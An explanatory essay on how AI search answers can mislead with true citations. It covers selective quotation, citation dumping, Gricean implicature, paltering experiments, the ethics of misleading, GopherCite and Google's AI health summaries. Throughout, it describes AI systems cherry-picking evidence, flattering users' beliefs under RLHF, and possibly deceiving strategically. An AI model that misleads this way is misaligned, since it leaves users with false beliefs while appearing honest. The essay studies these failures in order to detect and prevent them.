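# How AI answers can mislead through true citations

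## How can an answer mislead when all its citations are true?

Many AI systems now answer questions by searching for documents, writing up what they find and linking each statement to its source. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity do this when they search the web. The links let readers check an answer, and they also give people a reason to trust answers they have not checked. But checking the links will not reveal every fault. Every sentence can be true and supported by a real source, and the reader can still come away believing something false because the answer left out the evidence against it.

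Misleading people with true citations is much older than AI. People call it cherry-picking when it concerns evidence and quoting out of context when it concerns someone's words. AI adds a practical difficulty because the system searches, reads and selects the sources itself, and the reader usually sees only the result.

### Ten trials of a sleep supplement

Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a sleep supplement, all of similar size and quality. Trials A, B and C found that it improved sleep, the six trials from D to I found no effect, and in trial J the people who took it slept worse. A reader asks an AI system whether the supplement improves sleep. The system replies only that trials A, B and C each found a benefit. It links each claim to the right trial, and each trial's report confirms the claim.

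A reader who knows nothing else will probably conclude that the supplement works and that the research agrees on this, but the ten trials together do not support that conclusion. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as this kind of gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the relevant evidence and context warrant, whether or not the individual statements are true. Yi's example is a political post with accurate figures for US poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post encouraged readers to credit one president's policies and blame the other's, and gave too little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programs that also affected the figures.

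If a benefit counts as 1, no effect as 0 and harm as −1, the ten supplement trials average 0.2 and the three in the answer average 1, a gap of 0.8. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale to compare the documents an AI system read with its candidate pool, the fixed set of documents it could have read.

### How a system makes a cited answer

AI answers with citations usually come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents for a question and a language model writes the answer from them. The system first turns the question into a search query. A search for "supplement improves sleep" will tend to favor reports that use those words, and the reports of trials A, B and C are the most likely to use them. A search engine then ranks documents by shared words, similarity of meaning or both, and passes on the top results. Documents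 that rank too low are lost unless the system searches again.

Next the system chooses the passages that the model will read. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system in which each search returns at most 40 candidates. The model that gives the verdict reads at most eight passages, totaling no more than 16,000 characters, so it could not read one from each of the ten sleep trials. When the system searches again, it also repeats the selection, so a new passage can replace one it chose earlier.

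When the model then writes its answer, it can discuss only three trials even if all ten are in its input. The basic procedure doesn't require it to account for the other seven.

Standard RAG does not attach citations, so this takes a separate step. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on how systems link text to evidence. Among the 126 approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve documents before writing, while 18% write the answer first and then look for supporting documents. Writing first is a particular risk for the supplement question, because a search for documents that support "trial A found a benefit" need not turn up trial D.

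So material can drop out at the query, the ranking, the choice of passages or the writing, and a late search for citations will not bring it back. These losses don't make any sentence false, but they can be large. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested how well systems find the papers that inspired a piece of research. The search tool's top 100 results contained 70% of the relevant papers, and the AI agents recovered almost none of the rest. Of the relevant papers in that top 100, one agent kept 57% in its final ranking and another kept 48%. Together, these rates mean that about 40% and 34% of all the relevant papers survived both steps. The figures do not show that the losses favored one side of any question.

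A system can also find a document and not open it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about facts that had recently changed, such as who runs a company. In 53.6% of its searches, GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, answered from the short previews on the results page without opening any of the pages. The share fell to 9.9% when the researchers gave the same model a frozen set of results, so this behavior depends a good deal on the setup. The errors in this study were mostly false answers, such as naming a chief executive who had already left. Relying on previews could also matter in the supplement example, because a preview of trial A's report might show the words "improved sleep" and cut off before a qualification.

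A deep research agent is a model that goes through the cycle many times. It runs many searches in sequence, chooses what to read and writes a long cited report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientific work, gives the common loop as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. In some systems, such as Anthropic's Research feature for Claude, a lead agent hands parts of the question to subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. "The essence of search is compression," Anthropic wrote (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that the design also includes separate subagents for citations. In a system like this, trial D might never reach the lead agent if a subagent left it out of its summary.

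More searching does give an agent more chances to find trials D to J, but it also gives early finds more chances to influence later searches. Xiao and colleagues point out that one supporting document can lead an agent to run similar queries, find more supporting documents and stop before it finds the counterevidence.

### Three forms

Selective quotation means quoting a source or a literature accurately while leaving out what would change the conclusion. The three-sentence answer does this to a literature. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) calls much the same thing cherry-picking, and its definition requires that the contrary information be readily available. If nobody had published trials D to J, the answer would still leave readers with a false belief, but it would be odd to blame the system for selecting. An answer can also quote selectively from a single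 document. If trial A's report stated that the benefit had gone by the fourth week, an answer could quote the sentence about the benefit word for word and leave out the next sentence, which said it didn't last.

In citation dumping, an answer carries more references than its claims need, so that their number persuades readers or deters them from checking. The same three sentences could carry thirty links: the trial reports, press releases about them, news stories that repeat the press releases, and a dozen pages confirming that the supplement is popular. Every link would work and every page would support the words beside it, but a reader would need an afternoon to discover that there are still only three findings. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes a smaller example, in which the question is how long a character in *The Choice*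 spent in a coma. The answer puts five citation marks on the words "novel" and "the choice", which only identify the book, and none on "three months", which is what the reader wanted to know.

A responsive-seeming answer uses good sources to answer a question close to the reader's, as if it were the same question. Asked whether the supplement improves sleep, a system could cite excellent sources on how the main ingredient acts on the brain, or on how many people take it. A hurried reader may not notice that the answer never says whether it improves sleep. The three-sentence answer partly shares this fault, because it would be a complete and honest reply to "Which trials found a benefit?" The forms therefore overlap, and nobody can tell whether an answer misleads without knowing what the reader asked.

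All of them work because readers assume that a cooperative speaker has told them the part that matters, an inference that linguists call implicature.

### Faults that look similar

If the answer cited a trial K that nobody had run, the citation would be fabricated. Fabrication is the best-known fault of AI citations, and developers have found ways to reduce it. On Anthropic's page introducing a citation feature for programmers, Endex, which builds an AI agent for financial firms, reports that invented sources and formatting problems together fell from 10% to 0%, while references per response rose by 20%. A customer's testimonial deserves some caution, but even eliminating fabricated citations would not fix the supplement answer, because its sources are real.

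If the answer cited trial D as evidence of a benefit, the source would be real but would not support the claim. Such errors are common, and they are more basic than selective citation. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from expert forums to ten search-augmented models and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. An AI judge, whose ratings agreed well with those of human annotators, rated 30.6% of the citations as distorting their source. On a separate measure, 27.1% relied on an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

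Misleading with true citations is sometimes hard to distinguish from selective quotation. Seo and colleagues treat a claim that has lost a critical qualifier as a distortion of its source. In trial A, for example, the benefit had gone by the fourth week. An answer that says "Trial A found a lasting benefit" misstates the report, while "Trial A found a benefit after one week" is accurate but may leave the reader with the same belief.

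Wallat and colleagues describe another case, post-rationalization, in which a model writes an answer first and then attaches a source that fits it. Such a citation can be accurate and the answer fair, but the citation misrepresents where the answer came from.

Someone who checks links one at a time can catch fabricated and unsupported citations, but would find nothing wrong with any sentence in the three-sentence answer. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of checking treats support from one text as support from scientific consensus, and so misses cherry-picked sources.

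Every answer leaves things out, and an answer to the supplement question can safely omit journal names and the towns where the trials took place. One definition of bias in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) provides a workable test for omissions: whether a reasonable reader would need the missing facts to interpret the main claim fairly. One of the paper's examples is an article stating that a drug "was found to be effective in clinical trials", when the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was funded by the manufacturer. People will disagree about some omissions, probably including funding. The supplement is an easier case. "Of ten trials, three found a benefit, six found no effect and one found harm" takes one sentence, and the misleading answer took three, so lack of space does not excuse the omission.

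### Misleading and deceiving

An answer is misleading if it tends to leave a reader with a false belief, whether or not that was intended. Deception in the stricter sense also requires that the speaker want the false belief, or gain from it and act accordingly. Writers use these words differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes, and finds faulty, a dictionary definition of lying that requires both a false statement and an intention to deceive. Under that definition, the supplement answer would not count as a lie. In a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher Joseph Ellin counts true but misleading statements as deception and says deception can be inadvertent.

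*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also surveys 50 deception benchmarks, uses "deception" just as broadly, for outputs that systematically cause false beliefs. It treats the model's goal as a separate, empirical question. In its example, which also involves a supplement, a model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking the supplement for anxiety. The model could write the same sentence for any of three reasons. It may lack good information and produce something plausible. It may have mixed evidence but agree with what the user seems to believe, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

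The ten-trial answer allows a similar range of explanations. Chance is an unlikely one, since a system that picked three of the ten trials at random would choose A, B and C once in 120 tries. A query containing the word "improves" could have favored the positive trials, as could a habit the model learned from human ratings. Neither involves any wish to fool the reader. Shi and colleagues call an output strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose the output on that basis. Researchers look for such evidence by varying a model's incentives, reading its written reasoning or probing its internal states.

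The right fix depends on the answer to that question. Better search would fix a narrow query but do little about a model with a goal of its own. A researcher could test whether an AI answer misleads without settling that question, by showing the three sentences to a hundred people, asking them what the trials of this supplement have found overall, and comparing their replies with the ten results.

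## Why do people draw false conclusions from true statements?

None of the three sentences in the supplement answer states that the supplement works or that the other trials agree. The reader infers both. This would be sensible in ordinary conversation, because people rarely spell out everything they mean.

### Grice's account of conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation of how listeners do this. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that people who talk to each other are usually cooperating to some degree. Each expects the other to contribute what the exchange requires at that point, which Grice calls the cooperative principle. Under it Grice lists four groups of maxims:

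- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. (Grice has doubts about the "no more".)
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

In one of Grice's examples, a stranded motorist tells a passer-by that the car is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was closed or had none. The motorist therefore concludes that the garage is open, or at least may be. Grice called what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words an "implicature". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, people work out implicatures all the time,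 mostly without noticing.

Grice points out that a statement can be true while its implicature, what the speaker implies without saying, is false. Suppose a passer-by tells a motorist who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner, knowing that it is closed for the night. The statement is true, but the motorist will probably infer that the garage is open and walk there for nothing.

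The supplement answer misleads its reader in the same way. The reader asked whether the supplement improves sleep, and the system reports three trials that found a benefit but leaves out seven that found none. The answer seems intended to help, so the reader expects it to mention any trials that found no benefit. It mentions none, so the reader concludes that there are none, or none worth mentioning. The reasoning is sound apart from the assumption that the system has reported what matters, and nothing in the answer gives the reader a reason to doubt that.

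Another of Grice's examples shows why the supplement reader doesn't notice the omission. A teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy, and the letter states only that the student has excellent English and attends tutorials regularly. The employer knows that the letter should discuss the student's philosophy, and concludes that the student is no good at it, which is what the teacher wanted to convey. Grice calls this flouting a maxim, and it depends on the reader seeing the omission. A speaker can also violate a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously", which Grice notes may mislead. The supplement reader can't see the omission because they don't know that there were ten trials.

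Grice's definition also refers to what the speaker thinks, and people disagree about whether a language model has thoughts of that kind. Readers can draw the inference either way, because they only have to assume that the model is being cooperative.

### What readers infer from a citation

Grice's maxims extend fairly naturally to citations, though he did not write about them. Readers normally infer at least four things when a claim has a link. Grice observes that a speaker can cancel some implicatures by adding a clause, and the table applies this idea to the supplement answer.

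| What the reader infers | Maxim behind it | A caveat that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the claim when read in context | Quality | None that leaves the citation with a purpose |
| The source is representative of the evidence | Quantity | "These are the three favorable trials out of ten" |
| The system looked for contrary evidence | Quality and Quantity | "This search covered only reports of a benefit" |
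| The source bears on the question | Relation | "These sources concern the ingredient's effect on the brain, not on sleep" |

A caveat can cancel three of the four inferences, leaving the answer incomplete but no longer misleading in that respect. It can't cancel the inference that the source, read in context, supports the claim. It would make no sense to write that trial A found a benefit, link to the trial's report, and add that the report doesn't support this. Readers take a citation to mean that the source supports the claim, so an answer without that support needs a different source or a different claim.

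The caveat has to address the specific inference, though. A notice at the bottom of the page that AI can make mistakes gives the reader no reason to suspect that seven trials are missing. Adding "some studies disagree" wouldn't help much either, since it suggests that only a few disagree when most found no benefit. A vague caveat can even make matters worse. Grice describes someone who is asked where a friend lives and replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know the town, because a cooperative speaker who knew it would have named it. A reader may likewise infer from "some studies disagree" that the system had nothing more precise to report.

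Context can also cancel an inference, as it would if the reader had asked only which trials found a benefit. Few people expect a lawyer's written argument to give both sides equal space. But people who ask an AI search system a question have usually asked for an answer rather than one side's case, so they have no such reason for caution.

Extra citations can mislead in a different way. Grice defends his maxim against saying too much by suggesting that unnecessary information may mislead listeners, because they assume it was given for a reason. A reader who sees thirty links after three sentences may assume that the claims needed thirty sources and that all thirty support them.

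### Deception as a quiet breach of the maxims

The communication researcher Steven McCornack based his account of deception on Grice's remark about quiet violations. In the late 1980s, he described to students the kinds of situations in which other students had lied, and asked what they would say. Earlier researchers had usually told people either to lie or to tell the truth, but McCornack gave no such instruction. He expected to sort the replies into true and false, but he couldn't sort most of them because they mixed true and false elements in complicated ways.

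McCornack published the resulting Information Manipulation Theory in 1992. According to the theory, a message deceives when the speaker covertly breaks the maxims that the listener assumes the speaker is following. The speaker can do this by withholding relevant information (Quantity), giving false information (Quality), changing the subject (Relation), or being vague or obscure (Manner). All of these except giving false information can be done using only true statements.

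The three forms of misleading citation fit this scheme reasonably well. Selective quotation withholds information, and an answer that seems responsive shifts to a related subject. Citation dumping breaks the maxims of Quantity and Manner, because the extra links make the important ones hard to find. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) bases a detector of deceptive model outputs on the scheme's four dimensions.

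In early experiments by McCornack and Timothy Levine, people rated messages as more deceptive when they broke any of the four maxims, and false information had the largest effect. The pattern may not hold everywhere. In a 1999 study in Hong Kong, participants considered false and irrelevant information deceptive, but not omissions or vagueness. Participants in these studies could judge what the speaker had done, but the reader of a selective answer usually can't, so the ratings provide little evidence of how well an omission misleads someone who doesn't know about it.

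Jacobs et al. (1996), in *Information Manipulation Theory*, objected that McCornack had borrowed Grice's maxims but ignored implicature, and so had an implausible account of what makes a deceptive message misleading. In the supplement example, leaving out trial D misleads a reader who asked whether the supplement works, because that reader infers from the silence that there was nothing to report. So listing what an answer omitted is not enough to show that it misleads. McCornack et al. (1996), in *Speaking of Information Manipulation*, replied that the theory was consistent with Grice. They also reanalyzed their critics' data and found that it did not fit the idea that all deception comes from false implicatures about Quality. For cited answers it seems best to keep both ideas, because the maxims help an auditor look for what went wrong and implicature explains why the reader formed a false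 belief.

McCornack later conceded that the original scheme described deceptive messages rather than offering a theory of them, and in 2014 he and colleagues published a successor. According to this newer theory, people most often deceive by leaving out awkward information as they speak, and listeners can hardly ever detect this unless they already know what is missing. In the first formal test of the theory, *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), Morrison et al. predicted and found that false information was more frequent in deceptive messages than vagueness, and vagueness more frequent than irrelevance. Their predicted ranking did not include omissions, so it doesn't bear on the part of the theory most relevant to selective citation.

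### Paltering in negotiations

The most direct experiments on misleading people with the truth come from research on negotiation. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. It opens with a 1998 television interview in which President Bill Clinton, asked about Monica Lewinsky, said "there is not a sexual relationship". The present tense made this true, because the relationship had ended months before, but many viewers concluded there had never been one.

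Rogers and colleagues define paltering as actively using true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, in which the deceiver passively lets a mistake stand. Suppose a company's sales have grown for ten years, but its manager expects them to be flat next year. If the manager is asked about next year and replies that sales have grown consistently for a decade, that is paltering. The supplement answer also actively offers true statements, but whether it fully counts as paltering depends on whether the system used them in order to create the false impression.

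The research consisted of two pilot studies and six experiments. In the first pilot, 100 people recruited online read definitions of the three kinds of deception and then classified examples. They got an average of 2.58 out of 3 paltering examples right, about as many as for the other two kinds, so laypeople can make the distinction too. In the second, 52% of 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, compared with 57% for lying by omission and only 21% for lying by commission. Of the managers, 32% thought of their palters as honest, compared with 5% for lies by commission.

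People also seem willing to give up money to keep a misleading statement technically true. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year to a buyer who asks whether it has ever had problems. One group could either admit the problem or deny that there had ever been one. The other could either admit it or palter, which meant replying truthfully that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. A sale earned a $1 bonus, and the chance of a sale was 30% for admitting the problem, 60% for paltering and 80% for lying. Although lying was more likely to earn the bonus, only 55% of the people who could lie did so, while 71% of those who could palter did. No participant chose directly between lying and paltering.

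#### What paltering did to beliefs and prices

To test whether paltering works, the researchers had 80 students negotiate the sale of land, face to face, with trained assistants playing the buyer. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer's company had only built housing before but now planned a commercial development. When the student asked about the plan, the assistant admitted it, lied that the development would be residential, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." The researchers later revealed the buyer's real plan.

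| Sellers' responses | Buyer told the truth | Buyer paltered | Buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the buyer planned commercial use | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Lowest price they would accept | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Trust in the buyer before the reveal (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.05 | 4.82 |
| Rating of the buyer's honesty after the reveal (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |

The palter misled sellers almost as well as the lie did, and the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. The final price was the average of the seller's lowest price and the buyer's fixed $60 million, so paltering took about $3.6 million off the imaginary price and $1.80 off the student's real bonus.

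The trust ratings may matter more for research on AI answers. Before sellers learned of the deception, they trusted buyers who had misled them with true statements no less than honest buyers, and were about as willing to negotiate with them again. Asking sellers right after the conversation whether they trusted the buyer would therefore not have exposed the deception.

But the assistants followed a script and always offered $60 million, which made it hard for a deal to fail. In a later experiment, real participants bargained with each other in 98 online pairs. The researchers told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. When buyers were told to palter, 15% of pairs failed to reach a deal, compared with 2% when buyers were told to answer honestly. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers told to palter made 16% more profit, a difference of $1.6 million. With failed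 deals included, average profits were practically equal, at $10.6 million and $10.5 million.

These results are weaker than those from the face-to-face study. Only eight pairs failed to agree, and many buyers ignored their instructions. Of those told to be honest, 51% were, 20% paltered and 6% lied. Among the 48 pairs whose buyer actually paltered, 6 failed to reach a deal, compared with 2 of the 28 whose buyer was honest. That difference was not significant, and grouping pairs by what buyers did rather than what they were told to do loses the benefit of random assignment. So there is strong evidence that paltering changes beliefs, but only weak evidence that it benefits the person who does it or prevents deals.

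#### How both sides judged it

People who palter tend to judge it more kindly than the people they mislead. In one experiment, 258 online participants imagined being either a seller who had paltered about a car's engine or the buyer who later found out. On an ethics scale from 1 to 7, sellers rated themselves 3.42 and buyers rated them 2.49. Some sellers had first picked the honest reply, but the researchers asked them to rate themselves as if they had paltered.

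The gap was larger in the online bargaining. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while their counterparts, after learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. Buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than their counterparts did, at 6.1 to 4.6. That gap was smaller, but the difference between the two gaps fell short of the usual threshold for significance. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because people generally think well of their own conduct when they bargain.

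People who discover that someone has paltered, or misled them with true statements, treat it much like a lie. In another online experiment, 155 people imagined asking a potential buyer about plans for a property and then learning what the buyer had known. They rated the paltering buyer 4.49 for being unethical, the lying buyer 4.45 and the honest buyer 3.58. They trusted the paltering and lying buyers about equally little.

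A direct question makes paltering seem worse, at least to the person doing it. The final experiment asked 255 people to imagine they had paltered about the engine of a car they were selling. The buyer said in both versions that the engine probably had problems, but asked whether that was correct in only one. Participants who were asked rated their own conduct as less ethical (2.74 out of 7, compared with 3.41) and felt more obliged to disclose the fault. The paper's abstract attributes this judgment to the targets of paltering, but everyone in this experiment played the seller. The result is still useful for AI systems because their users have nearly always asked a question.

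The comparison with AI search has limits. Buyers and sellers know that their interests conflict, yet the sellers in these experiments were still misled by true statements. Someone who sees an AI system as a helper may be even less guarded. But the sellers had nothing to check, while a cited answer comes with links. The experiments don't show how much the links would help.

#### Whether the data are sound

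Francesca Gino, who co-wrote *Artful Paltering*, has been accused of data fraud in other papers. Three researchers who write Data Colada, a blog on research methods, reported evidence of data tampering in four papers she co-authored, not including *Artful Paltering*, and journals retracted all four. The bloggers also wrote that they believed many more of her papers contained fake data, "perhaps dozens". Gino denies falsifying data, and sued the bloggers and Harvard.

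In response, six researchers asked 143 of Gino's co-authors who had collected the data for 138 papers (The Harvard Crimson, 2023). The co-authors' answers about this paper appear on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*. Todd Rogers, Michael Norton and Maurice Schweitzer said Gino took part in collecting data for only one of the eight studies, the survey of managers. Richard Zeckhauser said he did not know who had collected any of the data. Rogers still had the survey data and posted it online, then reposted it in November 2023 after hearing that people could not open the first copy. The page lists no specific complaint about the paper's data. Many Co-Authors publishes such answers as received, without vetting them.

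If the three co-authors are right, the question about Gino affects only the survey, which produced the 52% figure. That figure already deserved some caution because it depends on what managers on a negotiation course were willing to admit. The experiments on beliefs, prices and moral judgments do not depend on the survey.

### Is misleading better than lying?

The view of the managers who called their palters honest has a long history. In a story that philosophers often retell, men hunting for Saint Athanasius met him without recognizing him and asked where Athanasius was. He answered that Athanasius was not far away. Many people admire this answer and would think less of the saint if he had lied. American perjury law makes a similar distinction between false statements and misleading true ones, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bronston v. United States*.

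The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is not in general morally better than lying, if everything else is the same. Saul tests this with pairs of cases that differ only in wording. In one, a man who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy cooks the dinner in peanut oil. When the guest asks about peanuts, the man truthfully replies that he didn't put any in. It is hard to believe that lying would have been worse. In another, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday and knows that he has since died, but tells her only that he was happy and healthy yesterday. If kindness excuses this reply, it seems to excuse the lie "he's fine" as well.

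Saul still has to explain why so many people feel that misleading is better than lying. They may partly be judging the speaker's character, since someone who takes trouble to avoid a lie may be showing a conscience, even if misleading is no better as an act. Saul also allows exceptions to this view in settings such as courtrooms, where lawyers have the job of pursuing evasive answers.

A critic can reply that the attempted murder is so bad, and the doctor's motive so kind, that either could hide a small moral difference between lying and misleading. The critic still needs a reason to expect a difference, and Felix Timmermann and Emanuel Viebahn offer one in *To Lie or to Mislead?* (2021). A liar commits to a false claim, while someone who merely misleads avoids that commitment. When a listener needs a firm assurance and the speaker gives a false one, the broken commitment may be an extra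 wrong. This is probably the best answer to Saul, but it doesn't support a general rule that misleading is better than lying. Timmermann and Viebahn think that avoiding commitment sometimes makes misleading worse than lying, and sometimes makes no moral difference.

Jonathan Adler defends the traditional distinction between lying and misleading in *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997), arguing in part that listeners are responsible for their own inferences. Someone who believes a lie has only taken the speaker at their word, while someone who is misled has also drawn an inference they could have declined to draw. Saul replies that a victim's part in causing a harm needn't reduce the culprit's blame. A mugger is no less guilty because the victim carelessly walked down a dark street. Clea Rees goes further in *Better Lie!* (2014), arguing that misleading is generally worse than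 lying because it exploits more of the listener's trust, including their willingness to work out what a cooperative speaker must have meant.

Adler's argument is strongest when listeners could easily have protected themselves. The supplement reader could have asked "Did any trials find no effect?" and perhaps received an honest reply within seconds. But the reader had no particular reason to ask. Opening all three links, which is more checking than most people do, would only have confirmed the answer. It seems unfair to hold the reader responsible for an inference that Grice treats as a normal part of understanding what people say.

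## How far can accurate quotation mislead a reader?

A word-for-word quotation is probably the easiest kind of citation to check. The reader doesn't have to decide whether a paraphrase is fair, and a computer can confirm that the words appear in the source. If accurate citations can protect readers from false beliefs, exact quotations should do it best. Researchers have tested this by building systems that can't misquote, and by asking people questions about a text when they could see only the parts an adviser chose to quote.

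### A model that could not misquote

GopherCite, an early question-answering system from the AI company DeepMind, shows that an exact quotation doesn't make an answer true, though its language model is far behind current ones. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how GopherCite sent each question to Google and drafted several answers from the documents it found. Each draft consisted of a claim, a supporting quotation and the title of the document it came from.

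A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from many candidates. When GopherCite wrote a quotation, the software allowed only candidates that continued an exact passage from a retrieved document. This technique, called constrained sampling, guaranteed that every quotation was verbatim. Without it, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training.

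Software could guarantee the quotation's wording, but people had to judge whether it supported the answer. Paid raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the raters' preferences and used it to choose the best draft. On a set of questions people had typed into Google, raters found 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported.

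The researchers gave the second model the quotation without the rest of the document, because they wanted it to judge what a user would see. So a quotation could score well even if the next sentence in the document contradicted it.

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported. In a separate check, raters saw the same answers without the quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, and found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. So at least 37% of the answers passed the first test and failed the second. Nearly all the answers were informative, so those that failed the second test were mostly false. The original model, which gave no quotations, scored 21.2% on the second test, so adding quotations barely improved the result.

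When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article that correctly reported the drink's slogan, "it gives you wings". Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these answers weren't literally true, but their training hadn't covered such cases, and the quotations did support the answers in a way.

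Menick and colleagues also point out that hardly anyone writes down that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. A system that has to quote something will therefore struggle to give the true answer. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, but there it could quote an article debunking the myth that they use only 10%. Many ordinary negative claims are also hard to support with a quotation. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, someone would have to check every president's occupation.

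The Red Bull answer pairs a false statement with an accurate quotation and is unlikely to fool anyone, whereas every sentence in the supplement answer is true. Cherry-picking is closer to the supplement answer, and Menick and colleagues warn that their method does not rule it out. They note that citing a study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. GopherCite supported each answer with a single quotation, so it could have quoted trial A accurately and left out the other nine trials.

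### Quotations and figures without their context

Quotation does prevent many other errors. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) compared several ways of writing cited answers, from stringing quotations together to rewriting freely. For the quoted answers, GPT-4 joined exact quotations, averaging 14.5 words each, with a few words of its own. Human annotators checked 1,383 sampled citations from these answers against their sources. Only three failed, and all three used a quotation out of context. When GPT-4 wrote an answer without sources and software found citations for it afterward, 34 of 193 failed.

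In one example, the question was what kind of right the right to property is under the Indian constitution. The answer quoted a web page: "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right." But the page was a multiple-choice exercise, and the quoted sentence was one of the statements students had to judge true or false. The statement is broadly correct, but its appearance in the exercise was no evidence that it was.

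Quotations were also quicker to check. Annotators took over 40% longer to verify a sentence when GPT-4 had merely reworded the quotations.

The test that found only three failures in 1,383 was narrow. A citation passed if its source supported at least one claim in the sentence. The annotators did not have to consider what other sources found, and Worledge and colleagues assumed that the sources were reliable. All three sentences of the supplement answer would pass this test.

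Figures can lose their context too. In January 2026 the Guardian reported on AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* reports that people who searched for the normal range for liver blood tests got neat numerical ranges. According to Android Authority, the summaries left out important context such as age, sex and ethnicity, although normal figures can vary a lot.

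Someone who searches for a normal range often has a test result to compare with it. If the summary gives a range without qualification, they will naturally assume it applies to them. If their result falls inside it, they may decide that nothing is wrong, even if a doctor would be concerned about the same result in someone of their age and sex. Business Standard reports that the Guardian's investigation raised this danger of false reassurance. The main complaint was missing context, but it isn't certain that every figure was accurate, so this is a likely but unproven example of misleading with true information.

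Google removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed the removals. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reported that slightly reworded searches could still produce a summary. A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the company does not comment on individual removals, but takes action when summaries lack context. In November 2026 Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and others in calling on the British government to set safety standards for health information from AI.

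### Advisers who choose what to quote

The liver case does not show how many people drew the wrong conclusion. To measure that, researchers need questions with known answers and people who can't look at the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) met both conditions using science-fiction stories. They gave a judge a question about a story, with one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The judge could not read the story but could question an adviser who had read it. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser one of the two answers to argue for, whether or not it was right. They call this setting consultancy.

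In each turn, the adviser could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, so the judge saw only a small part of each one.

The advisers in the main experiment were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the correct answer in 74% of 96 consultancies. But when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges were correct only 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. If the assignments split evenly, judges must have been correct about 88% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer.

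The judges were often too confident as well. They gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the correct one, minus 0.05 for each extra round of questions. A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped at once would score −1, while one who put 5% on the correct answer would score about −4.3. The average in consultancies with human advisers was −1.24, so judges would have done better on average to say "fifty-fifty" at the start than to consult the adviser.

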